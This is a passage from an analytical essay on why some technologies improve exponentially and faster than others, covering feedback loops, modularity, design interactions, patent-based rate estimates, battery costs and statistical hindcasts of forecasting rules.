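The two cases diverge when effort stops growing. Suppose both technologies stand at 1 and are growing by 0.07 a year when governments and firms freeze their research budgets. The self-improving technology keeps growing at 7% a year and reaches 33 after 50 years, while the other keeps gaining 0.07 a year and reaches only 4.5.

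Effort can depend on the technology, because better products sell more and the sales pay for research. This is Kurzweil's second feedback loop. If S is proportional to A^σ, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λσ−β), which is constant only if λσ equals β. Feedback through research funding therefore needs the same kind of exact balance as feedback through better tools to produce exponential growth. The funding loop also exists outside computing, since Gillette could fund the Fusion from Mach3 profits as long as customers would pay more for a better shave.

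Koh and Magee (2008) rely on this condition in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. They attribute exponential progress in both information and energy technologies to the steady accumulation of knowledge, since each improvement builds on what engineers already know. But they add that someone must still do the engineering, and they expect this to happen only where improvements bring in new revenue or market share.

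They also consider the rival view that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is close to what Randy Isaac of IBM believed. They object that Moore's law continues a trend decades older than Moore's forecast, and that other technologies followed exponential trends that nobody had plotted. This rules out self-fulfilling prophecy as a general explanation, but the chip industry's published plans may still have kept S rising on schedule after 1965.

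### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's dates in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

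Allen and Greaves argued that what they called the "complexity brake" makes it doubtful that researchers will understand the brain in time. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer researchers look, the more neural variation they find, so understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

In the terms above, Allen and Greaves are saying that β is large in neuroscience, perhaps above 1, which would make φ negative. Progress can still be exponential as long as effort keeps growing. Even with a β of 3, progress would grow at one third the rate of effort.

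While effort grows exponentially, difficulty has to rise faster than any power of A to stop exponential growth. For example, if each fixed step in understanding doubles the effort needed for the next, exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress. Allen and Greaves's observation about neurons shows that difficulty is rising but not how fast, so it is better evidence for slow progress than for a halt.

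Kurzweil had given the core of a reply five years earlier, in his answer to Kevin Kelly. He estimated that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated contains 30 to 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. On this view, the variation that Allen and Greaves describe is mostly the same few patterns applied repeatedly. Difficulty would rise for a while and then level off as researchers found the patterns, so it would be wrong to extend a β measured while difficulty was still rising.

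The reply is sound but incomplete. The genome's size limits how much there is to learn about the design, but doesn't determine how hard it is to learn. A short description can still take a great deal of work to find, just as a ten-character password takes far longer to guess than to type.

Engineers built large language models from scratch, so what slowed neuroscience did not slow AI. In other fields too, a β measured for one method may not apply to the method that replaces it.

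### Modular design

Information technologies have improved several times faster than energy technologies for more than a century. Self-improvement is one possible reason, but others involve how engineers design and build things.

Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, begins by comparing design effort. About 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into full production in three years, or about 900 person-years. An airplane with the same number of parts might take 5,000 people five years, or 25,000 person-years. Even a car, with only about 10,000 parts, took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

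Whitney, an engineer at MIT, cared about the question because his sponsors at DARPA, the American defence research agency, had urged his group to design mechanical systems the way chip makers design chips. He thinks physics, rather than custom or laziness, makes this impossible. Chips process signals, which need almost no power, but engines, gearboxes and aircraft have to deliver power, and that changes the design problem in several ways.

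Parts that carry power load each other. A propeller drags on the turbine that turns it, which changes how the turbine behaves, so engineers have to match the two. An element on a chip draws almost no power from the one before it. Whitney says that to isolate a turbine from its propeller to a similar degree, the turbine would have to be the size of a house and the propeller the size of a muffin fan. Because a chip element behaves the same in a system as it does alone, designers can test it once, put it in a library and use it a million times.

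Small errors also don't accumulate in a chip. A circuit running at 5 volts treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as zero, so a slightly wrong voltage is harmless. No machine that carries substantial power can tolerate errors of 10 per cent. A jet engine rotor, for example, will tear itself apart if it is even slightly out of balance.

Limits on weight and space also force mechanical parts to do several jobs at once. The casing of a car's automatic transmission carries the drive load, holds the fluid, muffles noise and keeps dozens of gears and shafts in position. A car with a separate part for each job would be too big and heavy. But an engineer who changes the casing to improve it for one job has to check that it still does all the others.

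Koh and Magee use Whitney's argument to explain why information technologies improve faster. Separate teams can improve independent parts at the same time, but when parts depend on each other, a change in one forces changes in the rest, and adding engineers shortens the delay only up to a point. They note that electrical devices have smaller matching problems than mechanical ones, which would also help to explain why energy transmission, now mostly electrical, improved faster than energy storage. They caution that differences in demand could still account for the gap.

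Whitney's own account reveals a difficulty in applying the argument to chips. Modularity explains how designers cope with twice as many transistors on a chip, but not how manufacturers fit them on. When Whitney asked people in the industry about the difficulty of designing chips, they usually talked about the difficulty of making them. Developing the manufacturing process for a new generation can occupy hundreds of people with interconnected problems of chemistry, optics, heat and stress.

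The advantage also comes more from low power than from processing information. Whitney warns that real chips depart from the ideal when too many hot components are packed close together, because they can upset the whole system. If he is right, chips should become harder to improve as heat starts to matter, even though they still process information.

### The number of interacting parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turn the same intuition into a mathematical model. A technology consists of a number of components, each with its own cost, and a change to any one of them affects d components, counting itself. A component might be a step such as moving a box across a room, which a firm can do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Improvement goes by trial and error:

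1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that it affects.
3. Draw new costs at random for the whole group.
4. Keep the change if the group's total cost falls, and otherwise throw it away.

In a simple model, a technology has a single component whose cost starts at 1, and each trial draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance of drawing a lower one is also c. A successful trial halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost, but successes get rarer as the cost falls. The cost therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

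With several interacting components, all of them have to do well in the same draw, or at least well enough to outweigh the ones that get worse. The chance of success is then proportional to the group's cost raised to the power d. Halving the cost makes success twice as rare when d = 1 and eight times as rare when d = 3. In the long run

cost ∝ (number of trials)^(−1/(γd))

where γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a component by itself, equal to 1 for the even draws above. Surprisingly, the total number of components doesn't affect the exponent. A technology with a million parts can improve as quickly as one with ten, provided each part affects equally few others.

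This result fits neatly into the effort equation. Let A be 1/cost and let S be the number of trials a year. McNerney and colleagues' formula then becomes the effort equation with λ = 1 and β = γd. For γ = 1:

| Components that change together (d) | Total trials needed to halve the cost | Total trials needed to cut it to a tenth | Yearly improvement if trials grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 10% |
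| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 5% |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 3.3% |
| 5 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 2% |

Two technologies with the same growth in effort can improve at rates that differ fivefold only because the parts of one are more interdependent. This model includes no self-improvement. Trials don't get cheaper or better designed as the technology advances, and the exponential improvement comes entirely from the growing number of trials.

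Some parts of a real design are more entangled with the rest than others, and the part that is slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. A part can improve through a change to itself or to any part that affects it, so how fast it improves depends on which of these changes is easiest. If one part improves much more slowly than all the others, the cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone improves that part. The jumps average out into a smooth line when many parts are equally slow. A smooth trend may therefore reflect many equally slow parts, which is a reason to trust it a little further than a jagged one but is not evidence of feedback.

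McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude. Engineers don't draw designs at random, and they often improve a product by changing which parts affect each other. Testing the model means counting interactions, and the count depends on whether one treats a car's electrical system as one part or as thousands. Nobody can measure γ independently, either. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing engineers' maps of many technologies with those technologies' records of improvement, in the hope that differences in γ average out, but they didn't make that comparison in the paper.

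### Gains from making things smaller

Chip makers have also had the advantage that a bit of information has no natural size, so they can store and process it in ever smaller devices. Halving the width of a transistor lets four fit where one did before and shortens the distance signals travel.

Shrinking components is almost enough by itself to produce Moore's law. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that components shrink by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. A flat chip can therefore hold 5.6 × 5.6, or about 31, times as many components after ten years, which is nearly five doublings. If speed rises by the same factor of 5.6, total computing power grows about 176-fold.

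Most other technologies can't shrink in this way, because they have to be a certain size to do their job. A razor has to cover a face, and a truck has to hold its load. Some technologies gain from getting bigger instead. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, cite a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace lowers its cost by about 40 per cent. But ten such doublings would require a furnace about a thousand times larger.

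Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anyone sold them. They trace the improvements to new materials, new processes and smaller features. Funk's essay *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) attributes most of the progress in two new kinds of circuit, superconducting junctions and resistive memory, to smaller features. It attributes most of the progress in organic transistors, organic solar cells and quantum-dot displays to new materials. Miniaturisation is therefore one of several routes to rapid improvement, and technologies that handle energy can use some of the others.

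Basnet and Magee combine several of these ideas in one formula:

rate of improvement = growth of ideas × scaling exponent ÷ interactions

The scaling exponent says how strongly performance responds to a change in a design dimension such as width, and the interactions are McNerney and colleagues' d. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 12 per cent a year. A technology with a scaling exponent of 2 and d = 1 improves by 24 per cent a year, while one with an exponent of 1 and d = 4 improves by 3 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

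Basnet and Magee simulate the growth of ideas as inventors combine old ideas into new ones. The simulation starts with ten ideas. In each period, every idea gets one chance, on average, to combine with another, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Since each attempt uses two ideas, the stock grows by an eighth each period, which is exponential growth.

Growth in Basnet and Magee's model is exponential because the number of attempts rises in proportion to the number of ideas. A fixed number of inventors making a fixed number of attempts would produce only linear growth. If inventors tried every possible pair of ideas, the attempts would grow with the square of the stock of ideas, φ would be 2, and the stock would reach infinity at a finite date. Basnet and Magee's exponential, like Kurzweil's, therefore depends on assuming strict proportionality.

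But their feedback differs from his because the ideas are in a common pool that engineers in every field, including razor designers, can draw on. In their model, all technologies therefore improve exponentially, and information technologies improve faster only because they scale better or have fewer interactions.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ about where improvement should be fast, and even more about what should bring it to an end.

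| Source of the growth | Where improvement should be fast | What should slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools, with φ close to 1 | Products that people use to design or make the next generation | Physical limits, but not a freeze in budgets |
| Growing research effort | Fields whose budgets grow quickly | Budgets that stop growing |
| Modularity and few interactions | Low-power devices with independent parts | Parts that start to affect each other, for instance through heat |
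| Miniaturisation | Devices whose job doesn't fix their size | Features only a few atoms wide |

The easiest sign to check is whether people use a product to design or make its successor. Computers pass this test, but razors don't. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a page for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, adds that automated factories now build computers with little direct human help.

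Razors fail most of the other tests too. They can't shrink below the size that a face requires, and the blades in a cartridge interact. Kurzweil's rule correctly excludes razors, but so would a rule based on miniaturisation or on interactions. Separating these explanations requires technologies for which they predict different outcomes.

Lathes are one such case, since they have the feedback but are high-power machines with closely coupled parts. If they have improved only as fast as other heavy machinery, feedback explains much less of the progress in chips. Funk and Magee's 13 technologies improved rapidly before anyone had put them into production, when they could hardly have done much to design their successors and had no sales to pay for the research. Their developers presumably used computers, but in that case computers were speeding up other technologies as well as computing.

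The tools explanation also fits the early history of computing poorly. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 means growth of 26 per cent a year, yet census tabulators did not help engineers design relay computers. Feedback through design tools can therefore explain only the later acceleration, and only part of that, because spending also increased vastly.

The most direct test is to compare the growth rate with the effort behind it. If self-improvement with φ = 1 drives the growth, a constant number of researchers should keep the percentage growth rate constant. If rising effort drives it, each researcher's contribution to that rate should shrink as the technology improves. When λ = 1, it should shrink by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. Economists have measured this for computer chips, among other things. AI that does AI research would complicate the measurement, because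 the technology (A) would then supply part of the research effort (S).

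## Improvement rates compared across technologies

Kurzweil's contrast between information technologies and everything else is a claim about rates, so checking it doesn't require knowing what causes the growth. It does require a list of technologies sorted before anyone looks at their trends, and a measure of performance for each that covers many decades. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT supplied both in a 2006 paper on information technology and a 2008 paper on energy. Magee had begun collecting improvement rates in 2003 because, as he told MIT News, a lot of things weren't going as fast as Moore's law.

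### A century of measurements

Koh and Magee classify a technology by what it acts on (matter, energy or information) and what it does (transform, transport, store, exchange or control). A blast furnace transforms matter, the electrical grid transports energy, and magnetic tape stores information. The classification doesn't depend on how fast a technology improves. They measured improvement in transforming, transporting and storing information and energy, but not matter.

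Each measure divides something people want by something that limits them. For a battery, that means stored energy per kilogram, per litre or per inflation-adjusted dollar. Each series tracks a function across successive devices, so the one for information storage runs from punched cards through magnetic tape to optical disks. Most series go back to the nineteenth century, and the fitted trends use only the best performance in each period.

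| Operation | Information: yearly improvement | Energy: yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 20.8% per unit of volume, 26.2% per dollar | 2.8% per kilogram, 3.7% per litre, 3.1% per dollar |
| Transport | 18.9% for bandwidth, 19.1% for bandwidth over distance per dollar | 13.2% for power times distance, 4.3% for the same per dollar |
| Transformation | 36.8% for calculations per second, 30.9% for the same per dollar | 5.3% for power per kilogram, 4.6% per litre, 6.4% per dollar |

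Energy technologies have also improved exponentially, contrary to the claim that only information technologies do. In all eight energy series, an exponential fits better than a straight line, usually by a wide margin. But information technologies have improved 1.5 to 7 times faster, which makes a large difference over decades. Calculations per second doubled about every two years, while energy stored per kilogram doubled about every twenty-five.

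Koh and Magee found the gap in every period for which they had data, going back to the telegraph in the 1850s. They therefore reject the popular explanation that energy technology improves more slowly because it is older and closer to its limits. They also found little sign of limits. Of the 14 measures in the two papers, only engine power per dollar had clearly slowed, with very little progress in sixty years. They suspect that makers had to spend money on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions instead. Elsewhere, new methods took over from old ones much as Kurzweil describes for computing. For example, alternating-current power lines levelled off, and high-voltage direct current continued the trend.

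The figures for energy describe the leading technology for each function, and individual technologies vary far more. The energy that capacitors hold per litre rose by 21.5 per cent a year, faster than bandwidth grew, but it started so low that capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. Mechanical power transmission, by shafts and belts, improved by 0.7 per cent a year. Rates within each information category are much closer together, so knowing that a device stores information narrows down its likely rate quite well. Rates for energy storage range from 3 to 21 per cent a year.

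The information series may not be plain exponentials either. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the six series with a family of curves that can bend up, bend down or stay straight on a log plot. They also corrected for the tendency of neighbouring measurements to fall on the same side of the trend, which makes the error estimates from ordinary regression too small. All six series bent upwards by more than chance would explain. Koh and Magee's rates of 19 to 37 per cent are therefore averages over a century in which the rates rose.

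Nagy and colleagues could not tell what kind of upward bend it was. A hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of straight lines with a break between them fit about equally well, though their forecasts differ greatly. The pair of lines scored best in five of the six cases, after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose between the three. The data stop in 2004, and Nagy and colleagues warn that a good fit to the past may not predict the future. They didn't run the same test on the energy series. If the energy series turned out to be straight, the upward bend would be a difference in kind between the two groups, and would support Kurzweil better than the difference in speed does.

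### Predictions for 1,757 kinds of technology

By 2020 researchers had reliable long-term performance records for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15 per cent of American patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to cover the rest by predicting each technology's improvement rate from its patents.

Singh and colleagues first had to sort patents by technology. Examiners used to file each American patent under two schemes, one American and one international, and a technology tends to correspond to the overlap between a class in one and a class in the other. The American class for internal-combustion engines has 62,113 patents, the international one has 35,318, and 20,575 are in both. The American class for image projectors and the international class for switchboards share two patents, fewer than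 the nine or so expected by chance, so the researchers discarded that pair. They went through all of the roughly 284,000 pairs, assigned each patent to the largest overlap it fell in, and kept the overlaps with at least 100 patents. That left 1,757 "domains" containing 97 per cent of the 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

The prediction itself uses citations. Patents cite earlier patents, and a patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Older patents and patents in heavily cited fields would score high for uninteresting reasons. To correct for this, the method compares each patent's centrality with its centrality in a thousand shuffled networks, in which citations change places only between patents of matching ages and fields. It then ranks the patent against others from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for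 a domain, X, goes into a formula of the form

predicted rate = C · e^(a + bX)

where a and b come from a regression on the 30 technologies with measured rates, and C is a small correction for working in logarithms.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee had tested this approach on those 30 technologies in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020). They used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the formula to a random selection of the technologies and predicting the rates of the rest. Centrality was the most reliable of the patent measures they tried and accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rates. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015), Benson and Magee used other features of patents in an earlier version of the approach and tested its predictions more than ten years ahead.

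Explaining 64 per cent of the variation is respectable, but it leaves considerable room for error. If true rates are spread about as widely as the predicted ones, the unexplained 36 per cent corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.5 to 2 in either direction. The predictions also depend on how patents are sorted. Assigning each patent to a single domain barely changed the average prediction, but it cut one domain's predicted rate to about a quarter of its earlier value.

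The slowest of the 1,757 domains was "Mechanical Skin treatment- Hair Removal and wrinkles", with 118 patents and a predicted improvement rate of 1.9 per cent a year. It is the closest domain to razors, though its label doesn't mention them. Hand tools for cutting and scraping had a predicted rate of 2.8 per cent, the same as candles. The fastest domain, at 228.8 per cent, was network management, which covers the software that lets one computer provide services to others. In the version published in 2021, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, hair removal was still the slowest, at about 2 per cent, but the fastest was "dynamic information exchange", also software, at 216 per cent.

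The highest rates are the least trustworthy. Growth of 228.8 per cent a year means that performance more than triples annually and rises nearly 150,000-fold in a decade, and it is hard to say what about network software improved that much. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software, so the formula is least tested where its predictions are most extreme. The formula is also exponential in X, so a modest error in X produces a large error in the rate.

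For a few technologies we can compare the predictions with Koh and Magee's measurements:

| Technology | Predicted from patents | Measured by Koh and Magee |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic information storage | 19.5% | 20.8% (all information storage, per unit of volume) |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% | 4.5–6.4% |
| Batteries | 13.3% (non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells) | 2.8–3.7% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 2.6% |

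The prediction for magnetic storage is close, but the three for energy are between two and five times too high. Some of the discrepancy may come from comparing recent patents with measurements that go back to the 1880s, and the categories don't match exactly. Still, if the formula overestimates improvement rates for slow technologies in general, the real gap between information and energy technologies is wider than the patent-based predictions indicate.

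The ranking is probably more reliable than the rates, and it supports a weaker version of Kurzweil's contrast. Singh and colleagues took 36.5 per cent a year as the rate for integrated chips under Moore's law. In computing and communications, 106 of the 174 domains (61 per cent) were predicted to improve faster than that, compared with only 95 of the other 1,583 (6 per cent). Some of those 95 are software classified under other fields, such as the programs that calculate settings for car engines, which were predicted to improve by 176 per cent a year. But 3-D printing, which shapes physical material, was among the faster improvers in an earlier study of 28 technologies.

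Most technologies improve slowly. More than 60 per cent of the domains had predicted rates below 12.5 per cent a year, and a minority of very fast ones raised the average to 19 per cent. The predicted rates were 7.3 per cent for packaging and 11.4 per cent for plastics moulding, so the domains that handle matter, which Koh and Magee had left out, appear to improve at rates similar to those of energy technologies.

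The evidence that the slow domains grow exponentially comes from measured series, not from these predictions, because the formula assumes that every domain grows exponentially. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found good exponential fits in all 28 technologies they examined, including those whose patent counts had not grown exponentially.

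If patents are a fair measure of effort, that last result counts against the idea that exponential progress comes from exponentially growing research effort. Singh and colleagues also report that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in predicted rates. They conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a field. But in the effort equation, the rate of improvement depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is, so a count of patents is a poor test of the equation.

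### Batteries

In the passage that Rieber quotes, Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that batteries "haven't improved their performance at an exponential rate" because they are chemical devices.

Koh and Magee's data contradict this. Between 1884 and 2005, the energy stored per kilogram in the best batteries rose by 2.8 per cent a year, or about 28-fold in total, and the energy per litre rose by 3.7 per cent a year, or about 80-fold. Exponential fits have R² values of 0.94 and 0.95, against 0.67 and 0.55 for straight lines. The two series cover roughly five and six doublings, far fewer than in computing but enough to tell an exponential from a straight line. The trend continued when the chemistry changed from lead-acid to lithium.

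The Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims, quoted in Physics Today, made the same mistake when he wrote that battery capacity shows no exponential growth like that of microchips and rises "just a few percent" in a good year. Growth of a few percent every year is exponential. Mims was right that it is slow, and the rate matters more to anyone planning a new phone than whether the growth is exponential.

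The energy a battery stores per kilogram rises slowly, and must eventually stop rising, for physical reasons. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* points out that chip makers can keep shrinking the features on a chip, whereas the ions that carry charge in a battery are large and take up space, as do the electrodes and the electrolyte. The chemical reactions also fix the voltage. This reasoning applies much less to cost, because a factory can make batteries with the same chemistry more cheaply.

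The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. The storage that a dollar buys therefore grew by 19 per cent a year, the same rate as the slowest of Koh and Magee's information technologies.

EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 price rise was only the second yearly rise since 2010, and that packs still cost 92 per cent less than in 2010 after inflation. The rise lowers the average yearly growth in storage per dollar from 19 to about 17 per cent, but growth had begun to slow earlier. According to iDNES.cz's *Baterie ve světě zdražily o pět procent*, the 2026 price is about a third below the 2020 price. Together these figures imply that storage per dollar grew by about 24 per cent a year until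 2020 and by only about 7 per cent a year since.

It is too early to call this a ceiling, because prices also depend on factors that have little to do with engineering. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the 2026 rise to soaring demand for energy storage and to trade disruptions. North American buyers paid $145 per kilowatt-hour and Chinese buyers $88, partly because of American tariffs. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) credits the 2025 fall to excess factory capacity and fierce competition as well as to a shift towards cheaper iron-phosphate cells. The firm's specialists expected prices to fall again in 2026, so they got the direction wrong even one year ahead.

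A forecaster who extended the long trend would have done much worse. In Koh and Magee's data, the energy a dollar's worth of battery could store grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 2005. At that rate it would have grown 1.6-fold between 2010 and 2026, but for lithium-ion packs it actually grew more than twelvefold. Lead-acid was still the cheapest kind in 2005, and Koh and Magee saw no trend that suggested lithium would overtake it. Lithium's fast improvement was partly catching up, because it started out more expensive than lead-acid and had to get cheaper faster to compete. The rate of 17 per cent a year therefore doesn't apply to batteries as a whole, but it does show that a chemical device can get cheaper about as fast as some information technologies for well over a decade.

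### When the label follows the trend

Forecasters who believe that information technologies improve exponentially may be tempted to call any promising field an information technology. Rieber reports that in *Abundance*, Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler count nearly all of medicine today as information technology, "and therefore on an exponential trajectory". They make the same argument for farming. They admit that some of the methods they describe look low-tech, but argue that the sciences behind them are "information-based" and so must be growing exponentially.

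The word "therefore" is the weak point in this argument. Koh and Magee's rates come from devices that store, transmit or process information. Their data don't show that a field will improve at those rates because the people working in it use information. If using information were enough, we should expect razors designed on computers to improve at those rates too.

Medicine is a rough test of whether calling a field an information technology predicts how fast it improves. Singh and colleagues predict that pharmaceuticals, their second-largest domain, will improve by 7.1 per cent a year. Techniques for making, detecting and copying biological molecules have a predicted rate of 5.6 per cent, the slowest of the fifty largest domains, although DNA sequencing, a neighbouring technology, has become cheaper very quickly. They predict 23.1 per cent for medical diagnostics. Some parts of medicine therefore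 improve about as fast as information technologies, but applying the label to the whole field would overstate the rate for drugs, which are physical substances even if chemists use computers to find them.

The word "exponential" can be used as loosely as "information". Rieber describes how Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether computing had grown exponentially. Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called progress linear, and pointed out how much better his new computer was than the one he had used in 1967. But Tuomi had denied only that the growth rate was constant. If "exponential" just means fast, almost any booming industry counts as exponential, though batteries do not.

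### Classifying a technology in advance

Koh and Magee's grid makes it fairly easy to classify a technology without seeing its trend. The forecaster asks what function buyers are paying for, and whether it acts on matter, energy or information. A DNA sequencer counts as an information technology because its buyers want the sequence, but a drug does not. A vertical farm transforms matter, even if computers control its lights.

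The forecaster should choose the measure of performance at the same time, because someone who picks it afterwards can usually find one that shows fast improvement. The choice of measure can matter more than the label. Power lines improved by 13.2 per cent a year when measured as power times distance, but by only 4.3 per cent when Koh and Magee divided that measure by construction cost, though they say their cost data for power lines are unreliable.

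Even a patent class can be assigned after the fact, because the patent office periodically revises its scheme and reclassifies old patents. Singh and colleagues used the revised classes because they wanted to describe technology as it is now. They say a historical study would also need the classes from the time of each grant, and so would a strict test of whether the label predicts the trend.

Many products fit more than one category, so it is best to classify their parts separately. Suppose a machine costs $100, half of it for electronics that get 25 per cent cheaper every year and half for a motor and frame that get 4 per cent cheaper. In the first year the price falls by 14.5 per cent. After ten years the electronics cost less than $3 and the rest costs $33, and the price is falling by under 6 per cent a year. The same applies to the clothing, buildings and food that Kurzweil expects to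 become information technologies. The computing in them soon becomes a small part of their cost, and after that their prices can fall only about as fast as the cost of cloth, concrete and fertiliser.

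## Forecasts replayed on past data

Koh and Magee's improvement rates describe past growth. A hindcast shows how a forecaster would have fared by extending those trends along the way, which the rates alone can't show. The forecaster pretends it is, say, 1985, fits a rule to the data up to then, forecasts the following years and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting year for dozens of technologies gives thousands of forecast errors, enough to show how wide a margin of error a forecast needs. Hindcasts also reveal rules that fit the past too well, as the razor hyperbolas did.

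### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first rigorous comparison of this kind. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They then tested six rules:

- Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.
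- Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936.
- Goddard's law, which uses each year's production instead of the running total, so that costs fall because factories get bigger and not because their owners gain experience.
- Three variants of Wright's law: one with a year's delay, one that adds Goddard's law and one that adds Moore's.

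The last of these fit past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The other five did about equally well, with Wright's law first and Moore's law close behind. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of rule. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

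Nagy and colleagues found that even the costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines followed Moore's law, though at a slower rate than those of information technologies. Their data, like Koh and Magee's, contradict Bill Gates, whom they quote. He thought exponential improvement was rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

### Farmer and Lafond's test

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far a simple forecasting rule can be trusted, which a ranking of rules doesn't show. They calculated how large the rule's errors should be and compared the result with past data. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen more than chance would easily explain. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power. About three-quarters of the 53 were chemicals and metals.

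The rule needs only six years of data. The forecaster takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over those years (the drift) and projects it forward from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond did this from every possible starting year, producing 8,212 forecasts, and used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift, which differs slightly from a trend line with noise around it. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of a product 30 per cent above its trend line. A forecaster who has fitted a line expects the price to drop back at once. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the price resumes its usual rate of decline from the new, higher level. They found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

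### Why errors grow

Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by the drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The typical size of the shocks (their standard deviation) is the volatility, K. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift by averaging them, and forecasts τ years ahead by adding τ times that average to the latest y. Two things can go wrong:

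forecast error = τ × (error in the estimated drift) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so the variance of their sum is τK². The typical size of the sum is its square root, K√τ, which grows more slowly than τ because good and bad years partly cancel.

The error in the drift doesn't cancel. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster then repeats the same mistake for τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². That makes τ²K²/m. Past shocks tell us nothing about future ones, so the two variances add:

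variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond call the part in brackets A, so the typical error in the logarithm is K√A. With 20 yearly changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the two terms of A are equal. With only five yearly changes, A for the same forecast is 20 + 80 = 100, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the past rate well enough. (With so few data the volatility is also uncertain, and Farmer and Lafond widen the margin further to allow for that.)

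The actual errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because the shocks weren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction of the previous year's shock. With a fraction of 0.63, the errors predicted by the model matched the actual errors at all horizons up to 20 years.

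That match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual series gives only about 0.25. Still, a single adjustable number could have failed to fit 53 technologies and 20 horizons at once.

Forecast errors kept shrinking with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that could be tested on a decent number of series. The older data were still useful, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, though few series were long enough to test this.

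### Three ten-year forecasts

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each technology are enough to make forecasts by hand. Transistors have a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, estimated from 38 years of costs, which give 37 yearly changes. Over ten years the logarithm of the cost should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5, and e⁵ is 148, so the forecast is a cost about 150 times lower. For the margin of error, A = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and its square root is 3.56. Multiplying by 0.24 gives 0.86, and e^0.86 is about 2.4. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the forecast, between a 63-fold and a 350-fold drop.

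The table repeats the calculation for DNA sequencing and for an American series on milk. The fifth column is calculated without the link between one year's shock and the next, and the sixth with that link set at 0.63.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error | Typical error with linked shocks | Typical error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
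| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | factor of 2.4 | factor of 3.2 | 1.7 |
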